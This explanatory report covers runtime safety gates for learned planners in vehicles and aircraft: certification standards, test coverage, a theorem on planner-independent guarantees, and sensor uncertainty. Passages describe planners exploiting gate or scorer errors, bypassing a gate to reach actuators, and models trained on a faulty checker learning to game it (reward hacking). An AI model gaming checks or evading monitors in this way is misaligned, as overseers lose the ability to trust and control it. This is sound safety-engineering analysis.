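The figures also combine many software releases, so they do not meet the formula's condition that the system stays unchanged. Suppose Waymo installed a new release throughout the fleet and restarted the count. To show with 95% confidence that the release's rate of serious crashes was below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, the cars would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. At the recent pace, that would take nearly four weeks, or about six if one serious crash occurred.

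## How do certification rules use proof and test?

Testing cannot show in advance that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, yet regulators regularly certify such software. They judge whether developers have met a list of agreed objectives, and seldom measure a failure rate.

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, lists the objectives for aircraft software. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, describes the standard's successive editions since the 1980s as collections of the industry's best practices for keeping errors out of software. DO-178C states that meeting its objectives does not establish a program's failure rate. The main reason to trust the objectives is the good safety record of aircraft whose developers followed them, but that record comes from conventional software.

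The objectives depend on the worst effect a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must exercise | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | MC/DC (explained below) | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision | 69 |
| C | Major | Every statement | 62 |
| D | Minor | No requirement | 26 |

### From requirements to code and tests

If DO-178C applied to the braking gate, its developers would start with a high-level requirement, such as "reject any proposal after which the vehicle could not stop before the obstacle". They would refine this into a formula for stopping distance, and then into code. Traceability means an auditor can follow each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

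Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests run. If the tests never run a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something no requirement calls for. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, stresses this last possibility, because assurance has to show both that the software works and that it does nothing unexpected.

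Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The braking gate makes one decision from two conditions: the final speed must be at least zero, and the distance needed must fit into the distance available. With the earlier values of 0.1 seconds for the period and 6 m/s² for the brakes, four tests produce every combination:

| Test | Speed | Proposed acceleration | Obstacle | Final speed at least zero? | Distance fits? | Correct output |
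|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m/s | 2 m/s² | 40 m | Yes | Yes | Admit |
| 2 | 20 m/s | 2 m/s² | 30 m | Yes | No | Reject |
| 3 | 0.1 m/s | −2 m/s² | 40 m | No | Yes | Reject |
| 4 | 0.1 m/s | −2 m/s² | 0 m | No | No | Reject |

Across tests 1 and 4, each condition is true once and false once, and so is the decision. But code that mistakenly used "or" instead of "and" would pass both tests. MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Only the distance condition changes between tests 1 and 2, and only the speed condition changes between tests 1 and 3. Tests 1, 2 and 3 together achieve MC/DC, and the faulty code fails tests 2 and 3.

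The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of truth values, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

Full coverage does not show that the formula is right. If the programmer had left out the term vT, the gate would calculate 34.0 metres instead of 36.0 in tests 1 and 2, and it would still pass all three tests. A test with the obstacle at 35 metres would expose the mistake. DO-178C separately calls for tests at the boundaries of each input range, which are more likely to find such errors.

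### What a proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis in place of many reviews and tests, including tests that check code against its requirements. The method must be sound, meaning it must never report that a property holds when it might not, and developers must justify every assumption. If they prove a property of the source code, they must also show that the compiler preserved it, because the objective concerns the program that runs.

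A proof runs no tests, so it leaves no test coverage to measure. DO-333 asks for four other things:

- The analysis covers each requirement completely.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output.
- The code contains no unintended flow of data.
- The code contains nothing that no requirement calls for.

A proof that the braking gate implements its formula would meet the first demand for every speed, distance and proposal. The proof would fail if the gate omitted the term vT. The requirements could meet the second demand and still not account for a car close behind, because the rule has no input for one.

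Developers still have to run some tests on the target computer to check, for example, that the program responds within its period, does not run out of stack memory, and is not disturbed by interrupts from other devices. The proof assumes these facts about the hardware.

### Why a learned planner does not fit

A neural network also runs as ordinary code that developers can trace to a requirement such as "multiply these inputs by these weights and add the results". But the planner's behaviour depends on its trained weights. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) contrasts these weights with the parameters of a conventional yaw controller, which engineers derive from physics or requirements.

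Code coverage also reveals little about a neural network's behaviour, because the code is mostly loops with few branches and a handful of inputs can execute every line. Researchers have proposed counting the neurons that the tests activate instead. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, judges that this kind of coverage is easy to achieve but not very meaningful.

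Goodloe, a researcher at NASA, attributes the difficulty to the lack of what he calls an actionable specification. A conventional specification states a starting condition and a required result, and the program is correct if every run that starts in that condition ends with that result. For a network that recognizes hummingbirds, developers have many pictures but no such specification of what a hummingbird is. Proof tools for neural networks have the same problem.

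A runtime gate needs a specification too. Goodloe points out that software can check whether an aircraft has stayed inside a geofence (the boundary of a permitted area), but not whether a classifier has correctly recognized a Persian cat. The braking rule is a specification that software can check, so engineers can use the usual methods to certify a gate that enforces it.

### Bounding an uncertified function

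The standards organization ASTM International turned this division of work into a standard, F3269, published in 2018 and revised in 2021. It lets a drone carry an uncertified "complex function" if a certified monitor can take control before that function breaks a stated safety policy. Cofer says the goal was for the US Federal Aviation Administration to let makers keep changing the complex function without having the vehicle recertified.

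Cofer's team built such a system for an aircraft taxiing on a runway. A neural network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images and steered by it. Conventional monitors made their own estimates from GPS, image processing and inertial sensors, and a selector used the estimate with the highest confidence. The team generated both the selector and a proof of its correctness from a formal specification. If the aircraft might leave the runway, the system commanded it to slow down or halt.

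The team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon to provoke failures. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that they can catch an error whose cause the team chose, but it gives little evidence of how often they would miss other errors. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component.

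*Formal Verification Tool Evaluation For Unmanned Aircraft Containing Complex Functions* (Herencia-Zapana, Lopez and colleagues) describes a monitor that General Electric built to the F3269 standard around an open-source autopilot. An engineer using the company's usual method took 25 hours to write seven of its requirements and 30 tests, and 20 of those hours were spent on the tests. With a formal tool, capturing the requirements took much longer, but the tool generated the tests in under a minute and the total fell to 19 hours. The comparison involved one engineer and a small part of the system.

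One published geofence requirement also shows that code can conform to its requirement and still be wrong. The monitor decides whether the aircraft is inside the fence by counting the fence edges that lie on one side of the aircraft, and an odd count means "inside". As printed, the requirement gives the wrong count if the aircraft is exactly level with the fence's highest or lowest corner. Two edges meet there, but the rule counts only one, so an aircraft outside the fence can count as inside. Code that followed the requirement perfectly, with full MC/DC, would contain this error, though the practical effect is probably small because an aircraft rarely stays exactly level with a corner.

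### An argument for military airworthiness

F3269 was written for gates, whereas MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria, assumes that engineers can verify a control function directly. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to meet the handbook's criteria with a neural-network controller. They passed the network's commands through a filter that changes unsafe ones only as much as needed to make them safe.

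Engineers verify the controller and the vehicle to conclude that an aircraft without a filter is safe. If the aircraft has a filter, they verify fewer properties of the controller and the vehicle, but also verify properties of the filter. The handbook does not explain why this evidence is as good as the evidence for an aircraft without a filter, so Rowanhill and colleagues wrote out the reasoning as an assurance argument, a tree of claims that ends in evidence.

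The top claim is that the network and filter together are safe even when the network outputs an unsafe command. Tests of typical and extreme scenarios give this claim direct but partial support. The rest of the support comes from the design, in which every command passes through a filter that outputs only commands that respect the safety constraints.

That step also depends on the filter's algorithm finishing in time and its barrier functions being correct. It must be possible to satisfy all the barrier functions at once. For example, an aircraft might have to climb to avoid a hill while staying below an altitude limit. If no command does both, the filter has no safe command to output.

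In the two sections of the handbook that they examined, on system safety and computer systems, Rowanhill and colleagues found two criteria that needed this argument:

- **Criterion 14.3.3** asks for an evaluation of whether software contributes to hazards. The argument satisfies it only partially, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent.
- **Criterion 15.2.3** asks for a plan to verify every function. The authors see no limitation here, since keeping within the constraints is itself one of the functions.

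They ran out of time to analyze other important sections, including those on systems and control behaviour. Their definition of a safe command also assumes that the aircraft carries it out correctly, so the argument does not cover a jammed control surface.

The design was abstract, so anyone who applies the argument to a real aircraft has to gather the evidence. Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 items, although their breakdown by type adds up to 55. The breakdown includes 11 proofs or mathematical analyses, 13 items about simulation inputs or results, and 6 reviews by peers or experts. The filter spares engineers from verifying the network in full, but a lot of work remains, much of it checking whether the models match the aircraft.

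### The rules in late 2026

The main new rules for learned components in aviation are still drafts. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. They planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft in October, with a target of 31 December.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes objectives for the learned component, such as data quality and performance. The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. Planners trained by trial and error are left to a later issue. The presentation does not mention runtime gates, and it leaves the existing standards for whole systems in place.

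In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would incorporate them into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference. In June 2026, the agency also released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present, and set a deadline of 12 August for comments.

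EASA asks for evidence about the learned component's data, robustness and performance, followed by monitoring in service. Its 2024 guidance also has a chapter on AI safety risk mitigation, for cases where an applicant cannot explain a learned model well enough. One option is to monitor the model's output and hand over to a conventional backup, so EASA treats a gate as a way to reduce the risk that remains after other assurance work.

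A United Nations forum approved rules on automated driving for road vehicles in June 2026. Under the formal notice for UN Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026), the draft counts as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a shorter estimate of about a month. The forum also approved matching rules under a separate agreement that includes the United States and China. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

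The UN rules require audited safety management, credible tests and simulations, and monitoring after sale. The law firm Sidley says the safety case is central to the draft global version. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if a person is supposed to take over but does not respond. None of these accounts mentions a requirement for a separate gate after the planner, so a manufacturer would have to argue for the gate's value in its safety case.

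### Where should the assurance sit?

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue for trusting learned components as little as possible and guarding them with layers of simpler systems, some of which can be assured to a high standard with conventional engineering. Classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for learned components.

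The best argument for their position is that engineers can already trace, test and prove a small gate. They cannot test a planner for long enough to show that its failure rate is very low, and they have no specification to prove it against. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reaches the same practical conclusion, calling runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers until someone can prove properties of the networks themselves.

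The argument for also assuring the learned component is that a gate leaves some risks uncovered. Under criterion 14.3.3, for example, the filter dealt only with hazards that somebody had written into its constraints. The planner also determines how often the fallback runs, and the fallback can cause harm. A gate can stop a bad plan, but it doesn't show investigators why the planner proposed it. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny after a failure and considers black-box systems unsuitable for such uses.

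The learned component can already be assured to some extent where its failure would have only minor effects. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that, under certain assumptions, a learned system can meet every applicable objective at level D with standard methods. But level D doesn't require structural coverage of the code, so this result avoids the hardest objectives. The paper leaves higher levels to future work.

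Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both kinds of assurance are needed. A guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of other vehicles, and it usually needs a learned component to detect them. The argument for relying on a guard is therefore most convincing for a constraint like a geofence, which a monitor can check with GPS and a stored map.

Under ARP4754A, aviation's standard for whole systems, developers may already build one component to level A and another to a level as low as C if the two are independent and a catastrophe can happen only when both fail. A planner with a level A gate could therefore be built to level C, which is also the highest level that the draft of ED-324 covers. The planner would still need substantial assurance of its own. A gate that takes its distance to the obstacle from the planner's perception software would not be independent, because one error there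 could make the planner propose a dangerous plan and the gate admit it.

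## Does the guarantee hold whichever planner feeds the gate?

A gate that admits only 5% of unsafe plans can still fail most of the time, because a planner may submit many plans to it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a counterexample. The paper is a draft preprint from September 2026 and reports no experiments, but its main proof is short enough to check by hand.

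A warehouse robot can illustrate this abstract counterexample. The robot has to drive through one of ten gaps between shelves, and all ten are too narrow. The gate measures each gap with a noisy sensor and admits a plan if the gap looks wide enough. Engineers have set the threshold so that a gap this narrow passes only 5% of the time. The planner proposes the first gap and, if the gate rejects it, proposes the next.

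The gate rejects all ten plans with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With probability 0.40, it admits one of them and the robot hits a shelf. With 50 gaps, the probability of a collision would be 0.92. In general, a gate that wrongly admits each unsafe plan with probability α fails with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ when a planner may try *k* of them.

This formula assumes that the gate's errors are independent. If one miscalibrated sensor shifts all the measurements together, the gate may admit every gap or none, and the probability of failure stays at 5%. In the worst case, the errors coincide as little as possible and their probabilities add up, so the gate fails with probability kα, or with certainty once kα reaches 1.

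| Unsafe plans tried | Errors all coincide | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

A planner that reads the same measurements as the gate doesn't need to retry. It may propose the gap that looks widest in those measurements. That plan passes whenever any of the ten would have passed, so a single proposal fails 40% of the time.

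### Why planners try many plans

Many learned planners already choose from a long list of candidates. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which the planner generates candidate paths, scores each with a trained network and returns the one with the best score. Some planners start from more than 8,000 precomputed paths. *DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for robot arms and reports that choosing among several sampled actions raised task success by up to 13.6% compared with taking the first one.

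One remedy is to make the test for each plan stricter. To keep the total at 5% for 8,000 plans, the gate would have to admit each unsafe plan at most once in 160,000 times. This works however the errors are related, but the gate would also reject many safe plans. It does not work if the planner can choose any acceleration in a continuous range, because the number of plans is then infinite.

Checking the same plan repeatedly can reduce the chance of error, whereas checking different plans increases it. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves that a majority vote over *N* independent checks of one answer is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), if each check is right at least two-thirds of the time. With 83 checks, the error probability is at most 1%. The robot could therefore measure each gap many times, but this would help only if the errors were independent,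 and a miscalibrated sensor would give the same wrong answer every time.

### The same gate with a worse planner

Even when a gate's error rate per plan is fixed, the share of admitted plans that are unsafe also depends on how often the planner proposes safe ones. Suppose a gate admits every safe plan and 5% of unsafe ones. If half of a planner's 1,000 proposals are safe, the gate admits 500 safe plans and about 25 unsafe ones, so roughly 5% of the admitted plans are unsafe. If only 1% of the proposals are safe, the same gate admits 10 safe plans and about 50 unsafe ones, so about 83% of the admitted plans are unsafe.

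Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programs written by language models. They used a benchmark's standard tests as the gate and a much larger set of tests to find wrong programs that it had accepted. Programs accepted from weaker models were wrong more often than those accepted from stronger models. Retrying did not help, because it gave a weak model more chances to pass with a wrong program as well as with a right one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that in mathematical reasoning, a larger share of accepted answers are wrong on problems that need more attempts.

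### Judging the whole set of plans

At each decision, the gate's rule and measurements determine the set of plans it would admit if the planner proposed them. The gate does not have to list these plans. The braking gate, for example, would admit every acceleration up to some limit.

Wan and colleagues call a gate setwise sound at a given level if the probability that the set of plans it admits contains any unsafe plan is no higher than that level. A plan is safe if the machine can carry it out without breaking its limits and the fallback can still take over afterwards. In the warehouse, the admitted set contains an unsafe plan 40% of the time, so the gate is setwise sound only at levels of 40% or higher, even though its error rate per plan is 5%.

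Their first theorem says that the highest probability with which any planner can get an unsafe plan past the gate equals the probability that the admitted set contains one. The proof has three steps:

1. The machine carries out a proposal only if it belongs to the admitted set. If the machine carries out an unsafe proposal, the set must therefore have contained an unsafe plan. No planner can make the first event more likely than the second.
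2. Now imagine a planner that knows the true state of the world and the gate's admitted set. Whenever the set contains an unsafe plan, this planner proposes it. The machine then carries out an unsafe plan in exactly the cases where the set contains one.
3. Any limit that holds for all planners must hold for this one too, so it also limits the probability that the set contains an unsafe plan.

The first step shows that setwise soundness is sufficient for a planner-independent bound on carrying out an unsafe plan, and the other two show that it is necessary. If there are infinitely many plans, the proof also needs a technical condition to ensure that the imagined planner's choice of an unsafe plan is mathematically well defined.

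No real planner knows the true state of the world, so "necessary" applies only to a guarantee that covers every conceivable planner. If engineers could prove that a planner proposes one plan per decision and chooses it without information about the gate's measurement errors, the 5% figure would be enough. They usually cannot prove this about an opaque planner, and they certainly cannot prove it about the planner's successors.

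Statisticians had already proved the same result for model selection. A researcher may fit many statistical models to one data set and report only the most striking. With ten possible explanatory variables, there are 1,023 models to choose from, and a 95% confidence interval from the chosen one may contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. In *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018) prove that intervals remain valid under every method of choosing if and only if they are all correct together with the required probability. Like the proof of the gate theorem, theirs uses an adversary who picks a wrong interval whenever there is one. They note that the argument uses only sets and choices, and nothing about regression, which supports the logic of the gate theorem.

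*Valid post-selection inference* (2013) notes that protection against every possible method of choosing a statistical model is generally more cautious than any particular method requires. Similarly, a gate that is safe with every planner will reject some plans that it could have admitted from a well-behaved planner.

### How the braking gate can meet the condition

The braking gate can check any number of accelerations against one distance reading without increasing its chance of error. Suppose its speed measurement is exact, but its distance readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the gate subtracts 0.82 metres from each reading, the result exceeds the true distance only about 5% of the time. When the result doesn't exceed the true distance, every acceleration the gate admits is safe, because the stopping manoeuvre fits within the real distance.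 Even if the planner proposed a thousand accelerations for that reading, the probability of failure would still be about 5%.

The warehouse gate fails more often because each plan depends on a separate measurement. To make it setwise sound at 5%, engineers would have to choose margins for all ten measurements together.

### Why the condition does not settle overall safety

A machine can be safe without setwise soundness. For example, the braking gate might wrongly admit an acceleration after which the vehicle could not stop in time, but there would be no collision if the obstacle then drove away. The plan would still be unsafe in the theorem's sense.

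Setwise soundness is also not enough by itself, because the fallback has to work and every command has to pass through the gate. Wan and colleagues therefore claim only that setwise soundness is sufficient for safety when these conditions hold.

Over a journey of *T* decisions, they prove that

P(the machine breaks its limits) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Each α is an upper limit on the probability that the admitted set at that decision contains an unsafe plan, whatever happened earlier. The last term, η, is the risk left in the design-time certificate. The certificate is the argument, completed before the machine enters service, that the machine will stay within its limits as long as it either carries out only safe plans or engages the fallback before any admitted set has contained an unsafe plan.

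If the certificate holds and no admitted set contains an unsafe plan, the machine stays within its limits for the whole journey. A violation therefore requires the certificate to fail or at least one admitted set to contain an unsafe plan. The probability of a violation is at most the probability that the certificate fails plus, for each admitted set, the probability that it contains an unsafe plan, which proves the bound. These failures do not have to be independent, and the planner can change halfway through the journey.

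The sum grows quickly. A gate that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the bound is 3.6% after an hour. After 28 hours, it exceeds 100% and is useless.

This sum can greatly exaggerate the risk, because one bad measurement may affect hundreds of successive decisions and the bound counts each of them. A second version avoids the problem by treating the measurements separately. It assumes that a state estimator, the software that turns sensor readings into speeds and distances, reports a range of possible values instead of a single one:

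P(the machine breaks its limits) ≤ Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η

Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside the reported range at least once during the journey. Each ε is the probability that the gate, at that decision, admits a plan that would be unsafe for at least one state in the range. The last term is unchanged.

### What changes if the gate is deterministic

A deterministic gate can make every ε zero if it admits only plans that are safe for all the speeds and distances in the reported range, and checks this by calculation instead of random sampling. Every admitted plan is then safe if the true state is in the range.

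For example, the estimator might give a speed range of 19.8 to 20.2 m/s and a distance range of 36.5 to 38.5 metres. The gate uses the highest speed and the shortest distance. With the usual 0.1-second period and 6 m/s² braking, accelerating at 2 m/s² would require 36.7 metres, so the gate rejects it. Coasting would require 36.02 metres, so the gate admits it.

The bound shrinks to Γ + η. The admission step adds no statistical risk, and the remaining risk comes from state estimation and the design-time certificate. Wan and colleagues conclude that a gate should calculate its decisions exactly and leave all the statistics to the estimator. The theorem that Mehmood and colleagues proved for their black-box version of Simplex also covers every planner, but it assumes that the gate is correct, whereas this bound shows where uncertain measurements affect the guarantee.

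### A wrong rule fails every time

A rule can have zero statistical risk and still be wrong. For example, the faulty braking gate that omits the term vT would let a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s accelerate at 2 m/s² with the obstacle 35 metres away. Even if the vehicle braked fully from the next cycle onwards, it would hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s.

A statistical gate might reject this plan 95% of the time, but the faulty deterministic gate admits it every time these values occur, so ε in those states is one, not zero. If the code implements the rule correctly but the rule is wrong about which plans are safe, the mistake is in the certificate instead. Either way, the failure rate depends on how often the planner proposes an unsafe plan that the gate admits, and testing with one planner may not show how often another will do so.

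*Generation, Not Selection* (2026) describes a simple case of such a gap in access control. A language model proposes rules for who may open which files, and a filter discards every rule that would grant a request on a list of known denials. The paper proves that no accepted rule grants a listed request, whatever generator proposes the rules, even a model that hallucinates. But the proof covers only the listed requests, so a rule that is too general can pass the filter and still grant other requests that should be refused.

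A planner can also move towards the gap without anyone intending it to. Xu and colleagues tried to improve driving plans by searching for paths that a trained scorer rated highly. Scorers trained on a fixed list of paths were accurate on that list but much less accurate on other paths, and searching with them produced worse driving than not searching. A planner that searches for admissible plans could exploit a gate's errors in the same way, although a scorer is not a gate.

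Developers who reward a planner for getting plans past the gate also risk training it to exploit errors in the gate's rule. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies models that learn from a faulty checker's verdicts. When answers that exploited the checker's errors were common at the start, acceptance rose during training while correctness fell. When such answers were rare, both rose throughout the recorded period.

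### Risks that the theorem assumes are independent of the planner

The bound holds for every planner only if Γ and η also hold for every planner. Wan and colleagues state this as a condition, which engineers have to establish separately.

Γ can depend on the planner if engineers calibrate the estimator on recorded journeys. A cautious planner might rarely approach obstacles at high speed, so the recordings would contain little evidence about the estimator's errors in those situations. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that an error threshold calibrated under one control policy is not directly valid for the next. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) compensates by widening the safety margin in proportion to the change in the policy. This restores a guarantee, but the argument for it still depends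 on the planner, because engineers have to measure how much the planner has changed.

A planner can affect η through plans that the gate correctly admits. For example, a new planner might accelerate and brake hard much more often than the old one. Each plan would satisfy the rule, but the brakes could overheat and no longer achieve 6 m/s² when the fallback needs them. The certificate has to cover the hardest use of the brakes that any admitted sequence of plans could cause, which a test with the old planner would not show.

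### Three ways to void the guarantee

The guarantee fails if the planner can bypass the gate and reach the actuators (the motors and brakes that carry out commands), for example through a forgotten diagnostic connection or a graphics processor that can overwrite the memory holding the gate's output. Wan and colleagues say that if the planner can bypass the gate with probability *p*, the probability of a violation is at least *p* times the rate at which it issues unsafe commands. Strictly, this is a lower limit on the probability of carrying out an unsafe command, since they acknowledge elsewhere that such a command need not end in a violation. The guarantee still fails in practice, because nothing limits how often an arbitrary planner issues unsafe commands.

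A gate that relaxes its check when the planner reports high confidence has a similar flaw. A planner that always reports full confidence would never face the full check, and poor calibration alone could cause this. Information from the planner is harmless if it can only remove plans from the admitted set. A gate may therefore use the planner's reported confidence to reject a plan, but must not use it to admit one.

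The third way is to change the fallback. Engineers might make the fallback brake at 4 m/s² instead of 6 to protect passengers and the cars behind. If they don't update the gate to match, its rule will still use 6 m/s², and the gate can admit plans that end in a crash, as it did on the wet road. The rule was safe only in combination with the old fallback.

### What "frozen" has to cover

Wan and colleagues allow developers to retrain or replace the planner without a new safety argument if the estimator's reported range, the admission calculation and the fallback stay the same. Their other assumptions require several more things to stay the same.

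| What must stay the same | Example of a change that voids the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Gate's code, rule and parameters | An engineer raises the assumed braking rate |
| State estimator | An update makes the reported distance range too narrow |
| Fallback | The vehicle brakes more gently when the gate rejects a plan |
| Path to the actuators | A new diagnostic tool can command the motor directly |
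| Types and limits of commands | A new planner steers as well as accelerating |
| Machine and conditions in the certificate | The vehicle starts towing a trailer |
| Time available to the gate | A larger planner slows the computer they share |

The last row matters even for a gate that needs no information about the planner's internals. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that treats the controller as a black box and predicts every state the machine could reach within a set time. The proof requires known limits on the controller's commands, and each check must finish before the next observation. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, checks averaged less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available. That average does not rule out an occasional late check, and a larger planner on the same processor could make one more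 likely.

The theorem also covers only one gate. A vehicle might have separate gates for braking and steering, each admitting commands that are safe on their own. Hard braking and a sharp turn can each be within the tyres' grip, but may exceed it together. Engineers would need a joint rule for both commands, or a new proof about how the two gates interact.

The estimator is the hardest item to freeze in a car with an end-to-end network, because the same network interprets the camera images and plans the path. If the gate takes its distances from that network, retraining the planner also changes the estimator, and the old value of Γ no longer applies. To keep the guarantee, the manufacturer has to give the gate a separate estimator and leave that estimator unchanged when retraining the network.

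## What can a gate guarantee when its view of the world is uncertain?

Suppose the braking gate's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 5 metres in either direction. In the usual example, a vehicle at 20 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second needs 36.0 metres to stop. A reading of 36 metres could come from an obstacle only 31 metres away, so the gate must require a reading of at least 41.0 metres. The true distance is then at least 36.0 metres, and the earlier proof applies.

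Allowing for measurement error makes the gate less permissive. An obstacle 45 metres away can produce a reading of 40, and the gate would then reject a plan that has 9 metres to spare. The gate is certain to admit the plan only if the obstacle is at least 46 metres away.

The gate again admits only plans that are safe in every state the sensors cannot rule out, a rule that works for any machine. Wan and colleagues point out that narrowing the possible states can only add to the plans that pass. A sensor accurate to 1 metre would reduce the required reading to 37.0 metres. As long as the stated accuracy is correct, a better sensor lets the gate admit more plans without weakening the safety guarantee.

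Sometimes the possible states include one in which no action could prevent a collision. If the sensor reads 36 metres, the obstacle might be 31 metres away, but a vehicle at 20 m/s needs 33.3 metres to stop. The gate rejects the proposal and the fallback brakes. The vehicle is still safe because the invariant guarantees that the true distance is at least the stopping distance, even though the sensor cannot confirm it.

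### Two situations that look alike

A cleverer analysis of the same readings might seem to avoid this loss, but a second theorem by Wan and colleagues limits what any analysis can achieve. Suppose the obstacle is either 35 or 37.5 metres away. Accelerating at 2 m/s² is unsafe in the near case and safe in the far case. The theorem relates three numbers:

- The risk, α, is the probability that the gate admits an unsafe plan in the near case.
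- The lost usefulness, β, is the probability that the gate rejects the safe acceleration in the far case.
- The distinguishability, δ, measures how much the gate's data differ between the two cases. It is the largest difference in probability that the two cases give to any event in the data.

δ ranges from 0, when the data look the same in both cases, to 1, when they always show which case is real. If the two cases are equally likely, a person guessing from the data will be right with probability at most (1 + δ)/2, which is 60% when δ is 0.2.

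The theorem states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof starts with the near case, where the acceleration is unsafe and the gate admits it with probability at most α. The gate's decision depends only on its data, so moving to the far case can raise this probability by at most δ. In the far case, where the acceleration is safe, the gate therefore admits it with probability at most α + δ. That probability is 1 − β by definition, which gives the inequality.

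With a risk of 0.01 and a distinguishability of 0.2, the gate can admit the safe plan at most 21% of the time, whatever algorithm it uses.

A particular sensor can do much worse. If its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 metres, δ is about 0.2 for these two distances. To keep the risk at 1%, the best possible gate must require a reading above 46.6 metres, which an obstacle at 37.5 metres produces only 3.4% of the time.

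Averaging more readings helps if their errors are independent, but the gate would need 53 of them to admit the safe plan 90% of the time at the same risk. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and taking ten readings a second would cover more than 100 metres while collecting them.

As with the warehouse robot, repeated readings do not remove a constant offset. If a sensor always reads 2.5 metres too high, an obstacle at 35 metres produces the same data as an obstacle at 37.5 metres in front of an accurate sensor. Unless engineers can rule out the offset, δ is zero, and the gate cannot admit the safe plan more often than it would admit the unsafe one. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that control theorists already knew the qualitative result for this extreme case. Their theorem quantifies the trade-off when the data partly distinguish the two cases.

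### Three ways out

The theorem does not make safe operation impossible. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to operate without working out which case is real.

Engineers can exclude the dangerous case at design time. If a shuttle runs on a fenced track where the only obstacle is a buffer at a known position, the gate does not have to handle an unexpected obstacle at 35 metres. The safety argument then depends on the assumption that the fence keeps other obstacles off the track, which a fallen tree could violate.

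The gate can also admit plans that are safe in both cases. Slowing at 1 m/s² for one period requires just under 35.0 metres, so it is safe at either distance. The vehicle keeps moving, and later readings may show which distance is correct.

If no plan is safe in both cases, the gate hands over to the fallback. Full braking stops the vehicle in 33.3 metres, which is also short enough at either distance.

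These are the only options if the gate must guarantee safety in every possible state. Engineers could instead accept a stated risk, such as the 1% above, but the inequality still limits how often the gate can be useful.

### One faulty sensor unit on an Airbus

All three options depend on the true state being among those the gate considers. The software between the sensors and the gate has to ensure this, and an error there can make the gate fail even if its rule is correct and its hardware is duplicated.

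On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth, Western Australia, when it suddenly pitched nose down. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, traces the upset to how the aircraft processed the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers automatically lower the nose. For about 1.8 seconds of the first pitch-down, the pilots could not have countered the command with their controls.

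Three units supplied the angle, and only one was faulty. It sent brief false values, or spikes, labelled as valid. The computers normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2. If either value differed too much from the median of all three, the computers reused the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next average without comparing it with the third unit's value.

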